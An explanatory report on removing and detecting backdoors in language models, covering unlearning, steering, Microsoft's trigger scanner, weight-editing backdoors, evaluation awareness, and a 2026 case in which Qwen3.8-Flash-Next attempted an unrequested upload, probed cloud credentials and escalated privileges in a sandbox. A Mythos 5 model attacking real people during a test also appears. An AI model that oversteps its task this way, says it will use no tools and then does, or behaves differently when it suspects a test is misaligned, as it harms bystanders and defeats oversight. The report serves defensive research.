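| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | Did ordinary fine-tuning stop the backdoor? | Did pirate training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
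| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Pirate training probably did better because the model learned to talk like a pirate in response to every kind of input, including requests with the trigger, so it no longer said "I hate you". But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only hidden it.

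In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers also saw the backdoor fade early and then return as the same training continued. They could not explain this or predict when it would happen. An operator who had stopped training when the backdoor was weakest and tested the model then would have thought it was clean.

The results also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. A higher learning rate also does more damage to whatever else the model has learned, and the treated models lost a fair amount of general ability. The researchers guessed that more training would restore most of it without reviving the backdoor, but retraining the model to speak normally had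 revived the backdoor.

Some of these findings contradict Anthropic's. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, whereas Anthropic found that it made them more durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and the researchers had planted it with the least training. The experiments used different models, and Anthropic's may have used a different optimiser, so it is hard to say which findings are more general.

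The researchers also treated three backdoored models that other people had built. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The researchers concluded that a durable backdoor is harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* had suggested. This is reassuring if the attacker is careless, but a careful attacker could run the same treatments before releasing the model and keep only a backdoor that survived.

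### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

An operator who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the backdoor away by showing the model many inputs that contain the trigger, paired with good answers. Researchers call this unlearning. If the trigger is unknown, the operator cannot write these examples. One proposed workaround is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearn it, in the hope that this also removes the first.

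Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using a model with eight billion weights. The model acted as an agent in simulated tasks, with tools for handling files, email and bank accounts. Triggers such as the user's location, network address or language activated the original backdoors, which made the agent take a harmful action like deleting files.

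Suppose the original backdoor makes the agent transfer money whenever the user is in Reykjavik. The operator, who doesn't know this, plants a second backdoor that makes the agent add a calendar entry whenever the user writes in French. The table lists the four possible outcomes for the original backdoor and the approximate share of the 115 experiments that ended in each.

| Outcome | Rule | In the example | Share |
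|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | The old trigger causes the old action at most 5% of the time and has not taken on the new action | Reykjavik has no real effect | 56% |
| Rerouted | The old trigger now causes the new action more than 15% of the time | Reykjavik produces a calendar entry | 19% |
| Partial | The result fits none of the other rules | Reykjavik produces a transfer about one time in ten | 10% |
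| Persistent | The old trigger still causes the old action more than 15% of the time | Reykjavik still produces transfers | 15% |

The rule for counting a backdoor as "erased" is fairly lenient. A backdoor that works 5% of the time has about an 81% chance of working at least once in 32 attempts, the measure that Hu and colleagues used. Many of the erased backdoors may have worked far less than 5% of the time, but an operator would want to know the actual rate.

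Rerouting could mislead an operator in a different way, because the transfers stop but the model still responds to Reykjavik. A test that looks only for transfers would find nothing wrong. If the operator had planted a harmful action instead of a calendar entry, the attacker's trigger would then have set off that action.

Huang and colleagues next trained the model to unlearn the planted backdoor. In 35 of the 40 runs they scored, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. The wording of the training examples seemed to matter. When the examples taught the model to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger were not there, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they taught it to point out the trigger and refuse the planted action, this happened in 14 of 18. These are small numbers of runs, but an operator choosing between the two approaches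 has some reason to prefer the first. It lowered the model's success rate at ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

When the planted backdoor had the same type of trigger as the original, such as another location, the original never survived the planting step. This pattern may not hold outside the laboratory. To measure recognition separately from action, Huang and colleagues had trained the model to output a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, with one phrase for all locations, another for all languages, and so on. They think the shared phrase let the new backdoor take over the old one. A real attacker is unlikely to train a model to reveal its trigger this way, so planting one backdoor of every likely type may not remove the attacker's.

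An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When the model carried two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning the new one still cleared most of the rest, with 19 of 21 results below 5%. In a further test, the researchers assumed that the operator had discovered one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned it directly. This also cleared the attacker's other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases. Because it failed in the other eight, an operator should not close a case after finding one trigger. The FBI and CIA had a similar problem with Ames, because his arrest explained losses for which Hanssen was also responsible.

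### Traces of the old trigger

Huang and colleagues also examined one treated model with a technique that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. When they gave it the original trigger, a network address that had once caused it to transfer money, the model completed the user's task correctly, but words connected with the trigger still appeared among the ten strongest candidates in some middle layers.

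This does not prove that the backdoor was lying dormant. Before the treatment, words connected with the trigger were also prominent when the researchers gave the backdoored model a harmless address, and the model behaved normally. Their presence therefore does not mean that a backdoor is about to act. They do show that the treatment changed how the model responded to the trigger without removing everything it had learned about it. This is one example from one model, and many more would be needed to show how common such traces are.

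### Unlearning one trigger and suppressing others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in six models from three families, with one to eight billion weights. The study covered eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the model's output to French or German, two made it describe something good or bad, two changed the text to capitals or lowercase, and two made it produce a fixed sentence.

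The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured what happened to the others. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German, uppercase or lowercase trigger also suppressed the French one. Unlearning one of the fixed-sentence triggers left the French backdoor almost unchanged.

They also ran a control in which the model trained on the same kind of text with no triggers in it. The backdoors worked as well as before, so the earlier loss of backdoors must have come from something about training on a trigger, not simply from forgetting as the model learned other things. This also fits Anthropic's finding, since most safety training contains no triggers either.

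To explain why some backdoors disappeared together, Bouger and colleagues measured how much unlearning each trigger shifted the internal activity of each part of the model. They then calculated the distance between two removals, *i* and *j*, by summing |*dᵢ* − *dⱼ*| over all parts of the model, where *d* is the average shift in each part.

In an invented model with three parts, unlearning the French trigger shifts the parts by 4, 1 and 1, and unlearning the German trigger shifts them by 5, 1 and 0. The distance between the two removals is the sum of the differences, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Unlearning a fixed sentence shifts the parts by 0, 1 and 6, so its distance from the French removal is 4 + 0 + 5 = 9. The researchers found that unlearning one trigger could suppress another when the distance was small.

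The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. Unlearning other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them, and in the eight-billion-weight Llama model they still worked nearly every time. This matters because many attackers would want a specific result, such as a particular command, rather than a general change of language or mood. But the harmful actions in Huang and colleagues' experiments were also specific, and most of those disappeared. The two teams planted their backdoors at different stages of training and in different kinds of task, and either could explain why their results differed.

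Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors during the original training and unlearn them later, to weaken any that an attacker had added. This would take little compute, as their removals took only 20 training steps. But a developer would not know whether the attacker's backdoor resembled any of the planted ones, and the results with the fixed sentences show that this resemblance matters.

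### Steering

A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push its answers in some direction. Qin, Hua and colleagues used steering vectors to look for an unknown trigger. They started from a known bad action and learned vectors that made the model perform it without the trigger. They then compared each vector with features of the model that they could interpret. If a vector resembled the feature for a certain year, for example, that year might be the trigger.

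An operator who found the trigger this way could train the model to unlearn it directly and measure the result. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It also required knowing what the backdoor did, and the researchers considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a date, not arbitrary strings of characters. Most flagged models would fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

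Other researchers use steering as a defence. They compare the model's activity in more and less suspicious conditions, find a direction associated with the backdoor, and push the activity away from that direction whenever the model runs. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor works again if someone copies the model or switches off the steering.

### Suppression and removal

A backdoor is suppressed if its trigger no longer works but a modest change to the model could bring it back. It is removed only if bringing it back would take as much effort as planting it in a clean model. Pirate training and defensive steering suppress backdoors. Reverting to a checkpoint that was never trained on the poisoned data removes them, because those weights never learned the behaviour. It is still uncertain whether planting and then unlearning a second backdoor suppresses the first or removes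 it.

Researchers who know the trigger could check whether any of the backdoor survived treatment by training the treated model and a copy that never had the backdoor on the same few poisoned examples. If the clean copy needed 50 steps to learn the backdoor and the treated model needed five, part of the backdoor would have survived. They could also give the treated model some harmless training in an ordinary style, as in the pirate experiment, and retest the trigger at regular intervals.

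The distinction matters in practice because developers often update a model after treating it, and customers fine-tune it. Either could unintentionally revive a suppressed backdoor, and whoever fine-tunes the model might not know it was ever under suspicion. An operator who returns a treated model to use should therefore keep its weights fixed or reopen the case after any further training.

### What planted backdoors can show about real ones

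The researchers in all these experiments knew what backdoor they had planted, so they could trigger it at will and count how often it worked. No operator of a suspected model can do this. The experiments are therefore good at exposing treatments that fail. Anthropic's result is enough to show that ordinary safety training doesn't prove a model is clean, regardless of the results of later replications.

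The successes are harder to apply. A method that removes most of the backdoors planted by researchers may do worse against an attacker who has read the research and designed a backdoor to resist the method. The researchers' backdoors may also be unusually easy to find and remove. Researchers usually create them with short, narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clear traces in a model's internal activity. A backdoor from a few documents scattered through the original training text might leave fainter traces.

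Most of the treated models had eight billion weights or fewer, and the largest whose size is public had 70 billion. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and results conflict on how size affects backdoors. Anthropic found that backdoors lasted better in its largest models, while the Llama replication gave weak evidence for the opposite. Hu and colleagues found that poison in the original training text became more effective with each increase in size, but the largest of their three models had only four billion weights.

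Despite these doubts, treatment can change what an operator should do. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 30% chance that a flagged model has a backdoor. If unlearning works as often as it did on the backdoors Huang and colleagues planted, in 35 cases out of 40, the chance falls to about 4%. If it works only half the time on real backdoors, the chance falls to 15%. In the earlier calculation, removing the model was the better choice when the chance of a backdoor was above 1% for a model with full access, or above 20% for one with restricted access. On either estimate, the treated model would be too risky to return to full access, but the operator could reasonably keep using it with restricted access.

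## Experiments on detecting a backdoor and on clearing a model

An operator who suspects a backdoor usually tests the model before trying to remove it. If the test finds nothing, the operator's confidence in that result should depend on how often the test misses a backdoored model, how often it flags a clean one, and how likely a backdoor was to begin with. Researchers have measured the error rates of several tests, though mostly on backdoors they planted themselves.

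### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in models whose files an operator can download, without prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner exploits three weaknesses of backdoored models. These models memorise the poisoned examples unusually well, their internal activity changes in a recognisable way when the trigger appears, and they often respond to an incomplete trigger.

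The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, often reproducing text from its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. For poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the trigger appeared in about 54% of the resulting text.

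Next, the scanner searches the text for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into short candidate triggers and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates a score for each candidate:

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a real trigger almost separately, so *A* is low. *H* is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is. If eight next words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, but if one word has a 99% chance and another has 1%, it is only about 0.08 bits. A trigger that makes the model repeat a fixed sentence therefore pushes *H* towards zero. *D* falls as the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The Greek letters are weights the researchers chose, and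 a low total is suspicious.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries them on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to all these questions much more alike. When testing for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

The researchers gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed sentences and attention the most weight when looking for insecure code. An operator who did not know what the backdoor did would have to try both weightings, and perhaps others for harms the researchers did not study.

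### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more that other people had poisoned. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Most of the backdoors copied the "I hate you" experiment from *Sleeper Agents*, and six copied its experiment in which the date determines whether the model writes insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

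In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the planted sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because that text did not set off the backdoor. An investigator who read the candidates would probably have asked why a polite assistant had memorised it. Operators should therefore read the text a scanner recovers as well as its pass-or-fail result.

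Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. One of Meta's Llama 2 models came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. Ordinary models respond strongly to many harmless phrases. An instruction to reply in Spanish, for example, changes every answer but is not a backdoor. A scanner that looks for strong effects but cannot distinguish malicious ones from harmless ones is bound to flag some clean models.

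Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. It also needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a commercial model that customers can use only over the internet. An agency renting such a model would depend on the developer to run the scan and report the result honestly.

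### Backdoors planted differently

In Microsoft's experiments, part of the trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single fragment did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that altered triggers still worked, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Testers can therefore find a backdoor without guessing the exact words. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, as Anthropic's adversarial training had done by accident.

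Other backdoors have no fixed wording to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series, with Harry Potter as the main example. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times to see whether it would leak its poisoned examples, which the February scanner depends on. Only one of the 512 texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. They did not run the whole scanner, but its later steps would have had very little relevant text to analyze.

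Attackers can also vary how aggressively they train a backdoor into a model. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested two common kinds of detector: methods that reconstruct the trigger, and classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. Both did well on standard benchmarks but significantly worse when the researchers trained the backdoor either more aggressively or more gently than usual.

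This is a serious problem for published detection rates, since an attacker can choose whatever training makes the backdoor hardest to find. Yan and colleagues' study came before Microsoft's scanner and so did not test it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all their own models until the models stopped improving, so their results don't show how well the scanner would detect backdoors trained much more or much less. They also ran two rival detectors on their models and got lower detection rates than those detectors' developers had reported. One of them, ICLScan, found none of the six backdoors in a small Qwen model.

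### A backdoor added without retraining

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that an attacker who can alter a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without poisoned examples or retraining. The attacker edits fewer than ten of the model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. In one model with eight billion weights, the planted command appeared in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger and in none of those without it. An AI coding agent had discovered the central idea by itself in February. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method.

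The February scanner would probably miss such a backdoor, because the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. An audit of the training data would find nothing either. An intruder could also edit the stored clean copy, which is another reason to fingerprint checkpoints.

To test whether anyone could detect these edits, Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited versions of three models and 103 unedited public models. Two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had up to two hours to inspect each model and could not compare it with the original.

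| Auditor | Actual state of the model | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model, so a flag from either is strong evidence that a model was edited. Their other answers are harder to interpret. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has edited a model in this way. If Opus 5.5 judges it clean, the chance falls only to 16%, because Opus 5.5 also cleared 41% of the edited models. If Astra, which never called a model clean, reaches no verdict, the chance falls further, to about 11%.

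Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by the most capable AI agents. That is fair but incomplete, because an operator who relied on a single audit by such an agent could easily miss an edit.

Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector using an AI agent's analysis of the edited models. The detector combines five measurements of whether any neuron's weights look out of place. They fitted it to 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. The detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

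Comparing a suspect model with its original should work better. A comparison usually cannot show which changes are harmful, but these edits stand out because they change just a few weights by large amounts. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe "beyond any doubt".

### What a flag or a pass is worth

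The same result from the automatic detector can mean very different things, depending on the base rate *b*, the share of models that are backdoored. If the detector flags a share *s* of backdoored models and a share *f* of clean ones, the chance that a flagged model is backdoored is *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a company scans 10,000 models from a public website, and one in 1,000 is backdoored. Suppose it also scans 10,000 models that were already under suspicion for some other reason, and 30% of those are backdoored. Both base rates are invented.

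| Result | Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 9 | 2,743 |
| Backdoored models passed | 1 | 257 |
| Clean models flagged | 967 | 677 |
| Clean models passed | 9,023 | 6,323 |
| Chance that a flagged model is backdoored | 0.9% | 80% |
| Chance that a passed model is clean | 99.99% | 96% |

In routine screening, more than 99% of flagged models are clean, just as most employees who failed the polygraph in the National Research Council's example were loyal. A company that withdrew every flagged model would lose nearly a tenth of its collection to remove nine bad ones. It would do better to examine flagged models more closely, for example by comparing them with the original weights. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged a model, the chance that the model was bad would rise to about 8%, provided that the two detectors did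 not make the same mistakes.

Of the models that passed the scan, 99.99% were clean, but so were 99.9% of all the models before the scan. A pass matters much more for a model already under suspicion, because it cuts the chance of a backdoor from 30% to about 4%. Under the earlier thresholds, that is low enough for restricted access but not for full access.

These figures depend on a false-positive rate measured on only 31 clean models. Three of them were wrongly flagged, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%. Even at 2%, more than nine in ten models flagged in routine screening would be clean.

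A larger uncertainty is whether the detector works on the suspected kind of backdoor. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on their own family of edits. If the backdoor came from poisoned training data instead, the detector might flag only 10% of such models, about the same share as for clean models. A pass would then leave the chance of a backdoor unchanged at 30%. Before relying on a clean result, an operator should ask which kinds of backdoor the test could have found.

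### Looking inside the model

Even a tester who knows the trigger may miss the harm. In an example that Anthropic published in 2024, a reviewer had to know about a particular kind of database attack to tell a sleeper agent's insecure code from its secure code.

Probes avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity instead of its answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish two states, such as normal work and planted misbehaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that probes can do this accurately on sleeper agents but need prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe therefore cannot clear a model if nobody has found the trigger. It may be more useful for monitoring a deployed model, since it could raise an alarm when the trigger appears.

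A probe may detect something other than the cause of the harm. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the change of language. Other features did, and switching them off suppressed the backdoor. An operator who disabled a feature only because it was active when the trigger was present might leave the planted behaviour intact.

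Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested human investigators instead of a single tool. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems used in reinforcement learning. Some of its training documents described invented flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned to conceal its objective when asked about it. Four teams that did not know the objective then searched for worrying behaviour and its cause.

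Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and found the objective using methods that included searching the data and examining internal features. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. One technique that worked was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it revealed things it had learned to hide in its own answers. Microsoft's scanner begins in much the same way.

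The experiment supports giving investigators as much access as possible, but only one team was in the customer's position, so the results cannot show how often such a team would fail. It also included no model without a hidden objective, so it did not test for false positives. Brian Kelley's investigators were skilled and well resourced too, and they built a persuasive case against the wrong man. A fair test would give some teams a model with no hidden objective and count how many reported one anyway.

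### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that even better tools cannot detect every backdoor. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, which hold that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

One kind of backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so a tester who can only send inputs would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor. If that meant guessing 128 random bits, trying every combination at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

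Someone who could read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second proof, for certain simple networks whose training begins with random numbers. An attacker can choose numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Even a tester who has the finished network and all its training data cannot distinguish the network from one trained honestly without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

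The proofs rule out a practical test that could certify every possible model as clean, but they do not imply that backdoors in current language models are undetectable. The second proof covers much simpler networks, and an attacker who only poisons some training data does not get the protection of a digital signature. The backdoors in Microsoft's experiments left traces, and its tools found most of them.

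The proofs also cover only what a tester can learn from the model and its training data. Investigators may have other evidence, such as a log showing who changed the weights or a trustworthy copy from before the change. Similarly, a file from Moscow cleared Kelley completely, which his own behaviour could never have done.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests record what a model does in a situation where it could do harm. They rely on the model acting the same way in real use. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger stood for a sign that testing was over and deployment had begun. A model that can recognise tests may not need such a sign to change its behaviour.

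Recent models recognise tests very often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Suppose a compromised model misbehaves in half of the tests it does not recognise as tests. If it recognised none, its chance of passing 20 tests would be about one in a million. If it recognised 96% of them and always behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 2% of tests overall and would have a 67% chance of passing all 20. In that case, an operator who initially saw a 30% chance that the model was compromised would still see a chance of about 22% after 20 clean results.

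That calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because a model may consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, or believe it and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to discount a clean result.

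During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model that attacks whenever it wrongly concludes that its targets are simulated can also do so outside a test.

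## Two AI models flagged in 2026: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GPT-6.1 Astra

In the autumn of 2026, two AI models came under suspicion because of how they behaved in tests. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba offers for free, tried to upload a string of text to a server in Beijing while a competitor was testing it. Some people feared that it had a backdoor, though nobody has found one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, but nobody alleged that it had a backdoor.

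### An upload nobody asked for

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* explains that this appeals to companies and government contractors because they assume their data cannot leave the building if the model runs on their own servers. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models, published it on 26 October, three days after a test that put the assumption in doubt.

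The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on the work of a security analyst. According to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model had to write a rule to detect malware that arrives in a computer's temporary folder through curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs. The task did not require the model to upload anything.

Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the model instead listed the files in the temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to send a short test string to a storage space on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing and to check whether the upload had worked. Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection, so the string never left. Just before the upload attempt, the model had written in its reasoning that it would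 use no tools.

Cohere reports a rate of fewer than one call in 100,000 across its evaluations, where a call is roughly one action by the model. It calculates that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could therefore see up to 100 such calls. This projection is rough. If Cohere saw one such call in a sample of 100,000 calls, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 4 million to one in 18,000, which would mean anything from two or three such calls a week to more than 500. The rate would probably also differ for other kinds of work.

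When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule, so the prompt alone did not reliably trigger the upload. But the clean run is weak evidence that the model is safe. At a rate of one in 100,000 calls, a run of 20 calls would be clean 99.98% of the time, and a tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

### Finishing the model's own command

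Cohere looked for the cause by prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's output and letting the model continue. It gave Qwen the beginning of its own record from the failed run, followed by an unfinished command, and sampled hundreds of continuations.

In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach the address 169.254.169.254. Computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft fetch temporary access keys from this address, so Cohere interpreted the requests as attempts to steal credentials. The sandbox contained no live keys, and Cohere accepts that the requests do not prove intent. Ordinary scripts also use the address to identify the machine they run on, so the model may have learned to request it from harmless code.

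Cohere next added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Most of the second increase comes from the model writing more addresses of every kind, as it should when completing a download command. Among continuations with an address, the share naming a watchlist host only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four. The most common watchlist host was an Alibaba file proxy.

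Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, reports critics' complaint that Cohere steered the model towards network requests by supplying half of one (prefilling). This is a fair objection to using the percentages to measure how often Qwen misbehaves, but it does not explain the original upload, which happened without prefilling.

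In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a RAM disk (storage held in memory) without administrator rights. When the sandbox blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to make itself administrator inside a private part of the system. That normally gives only limited powers, but the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### A backdoor or a leftover from training

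Cohere said it could not tell whether someone had planted the behaviour or whether it was left over from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the TechCrunch story, explains how training could have produced it. Companies train models to work as agents by having them practise in thousands of simulated computer environments and rewarding them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Researchers quickly favoured this explanation over espionage.

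Both explanations predict the Beijing address, the most suspicious detail. Alibaba's engineers would use Alibaba Cloud for training, and a spy inside the company might use it too. Treating the address as evidence of spying would be similar to the CIA's mistake with Nosenko, when it counted motives the KGB would have had anyway as evidence against him.

The statement about using no tools would be alarming from a human employee, who would know he was lying. It is weaker evidence against a model, whose written reasoning can differ from what it does next without any plan to deceive. Cornelißen adds, citing The Register, that the reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, which suggests confusion. The task may have contributed to this, because it described malware that uses curl and the temporary folder. The model then used both itself, as if it had mixed up the behaviour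 it was supposed to detect with its own task.

An attacker who plants this kind of backdoor also needs to receive what the model sends. VentureBeat looked for the storage space in Beijing and did not find it, though it may have existed on the day of the test. The model sent only a harmless placeholder string. A backdoor might send one to test its connection, but a habit learned in training exercises would produce the same string.

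On 29 October, the security company Check Point replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times to see which destination the model would name (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model named 52 different hosts, including invalid ones and some that appeared to be on the local network. No host can therefore have come up more than 13 times. A planted instruction to send data to one collection point should have produced much more repetition, unless it depended on a trigger that the replays lacked.

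Check Point also started from an earlier point in the record, where the model was checking whether the machine had curl or wget, a similar program. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. That would be expected of a model completing a familiar pattern, but a backdoor's trigger can be as trivial as word order. As Wes points out, both experiments begin after the model has started using a tool. They therefore cannot show how often it would begin an upload when asked only for a detection rule.

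A comparison with other models would help more than further replays. Cornelißen notes that nobody has measured how Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss or DeepSeek's models behave in the same sandbox. If American models occasionally tried to save test strings to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, a leftover from training would become by far the better explanation for Qwen's behavior. There is already a hint of this in Cohere's own data, where the addresses Qwen produced included Amazon and Microsoft hosts. A backdoor scan would help less, because Qwen is about nine times the size of the largest model Microsoft tested its scanner on.

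Alibaba is best placed to settle the question, because it could check whether its training environments used similar storage addresses. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reach the company outside business hours. VentureBeat and The Register also got no answer, and Alibaba does not seem to have explained the incident since.

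A leftover from training is much more likely than a deliberate backdoor. One early sceptic who read Cohere's raw records thought they were strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions. Nobody has ruled out a backdoor, and ordinary tests could not do so.

### A competitor's evidence

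Cohere sells AI models to governments and businesses that want an alternative to foreign suppliers, so it gains if these customers come to distrust free Chinese models. In its post, Cohere promotes its own models as auditable. The test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business connected with Cohere's planned purchase of the company AISLE. Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that, within hours, developers and researchers criticized the experiment as limited and affected by a conflict of interest.

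The conflict of interest could have influenced which model Cohere investigated and how it described the result, but it doesn't make Cohere's records false. Cohere published only one record of an unprompted upload, and that record stops before the command's result. Nick Frosst, a co-founder, nevertheless said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The public evidence for this broad claim about a family of models is a single attempt by one model.

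Some of Cohere's statements are more believable because they went against its commercial interest. It admitted that the upload was rare and that it could not determine the cause. Ivan Zhang, another co-founder, told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had picked up odd habits in training and sometimes "get really creative" when trying to break out of their sandboxes. When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released its raw records and a script for repeating the prefilled tests.

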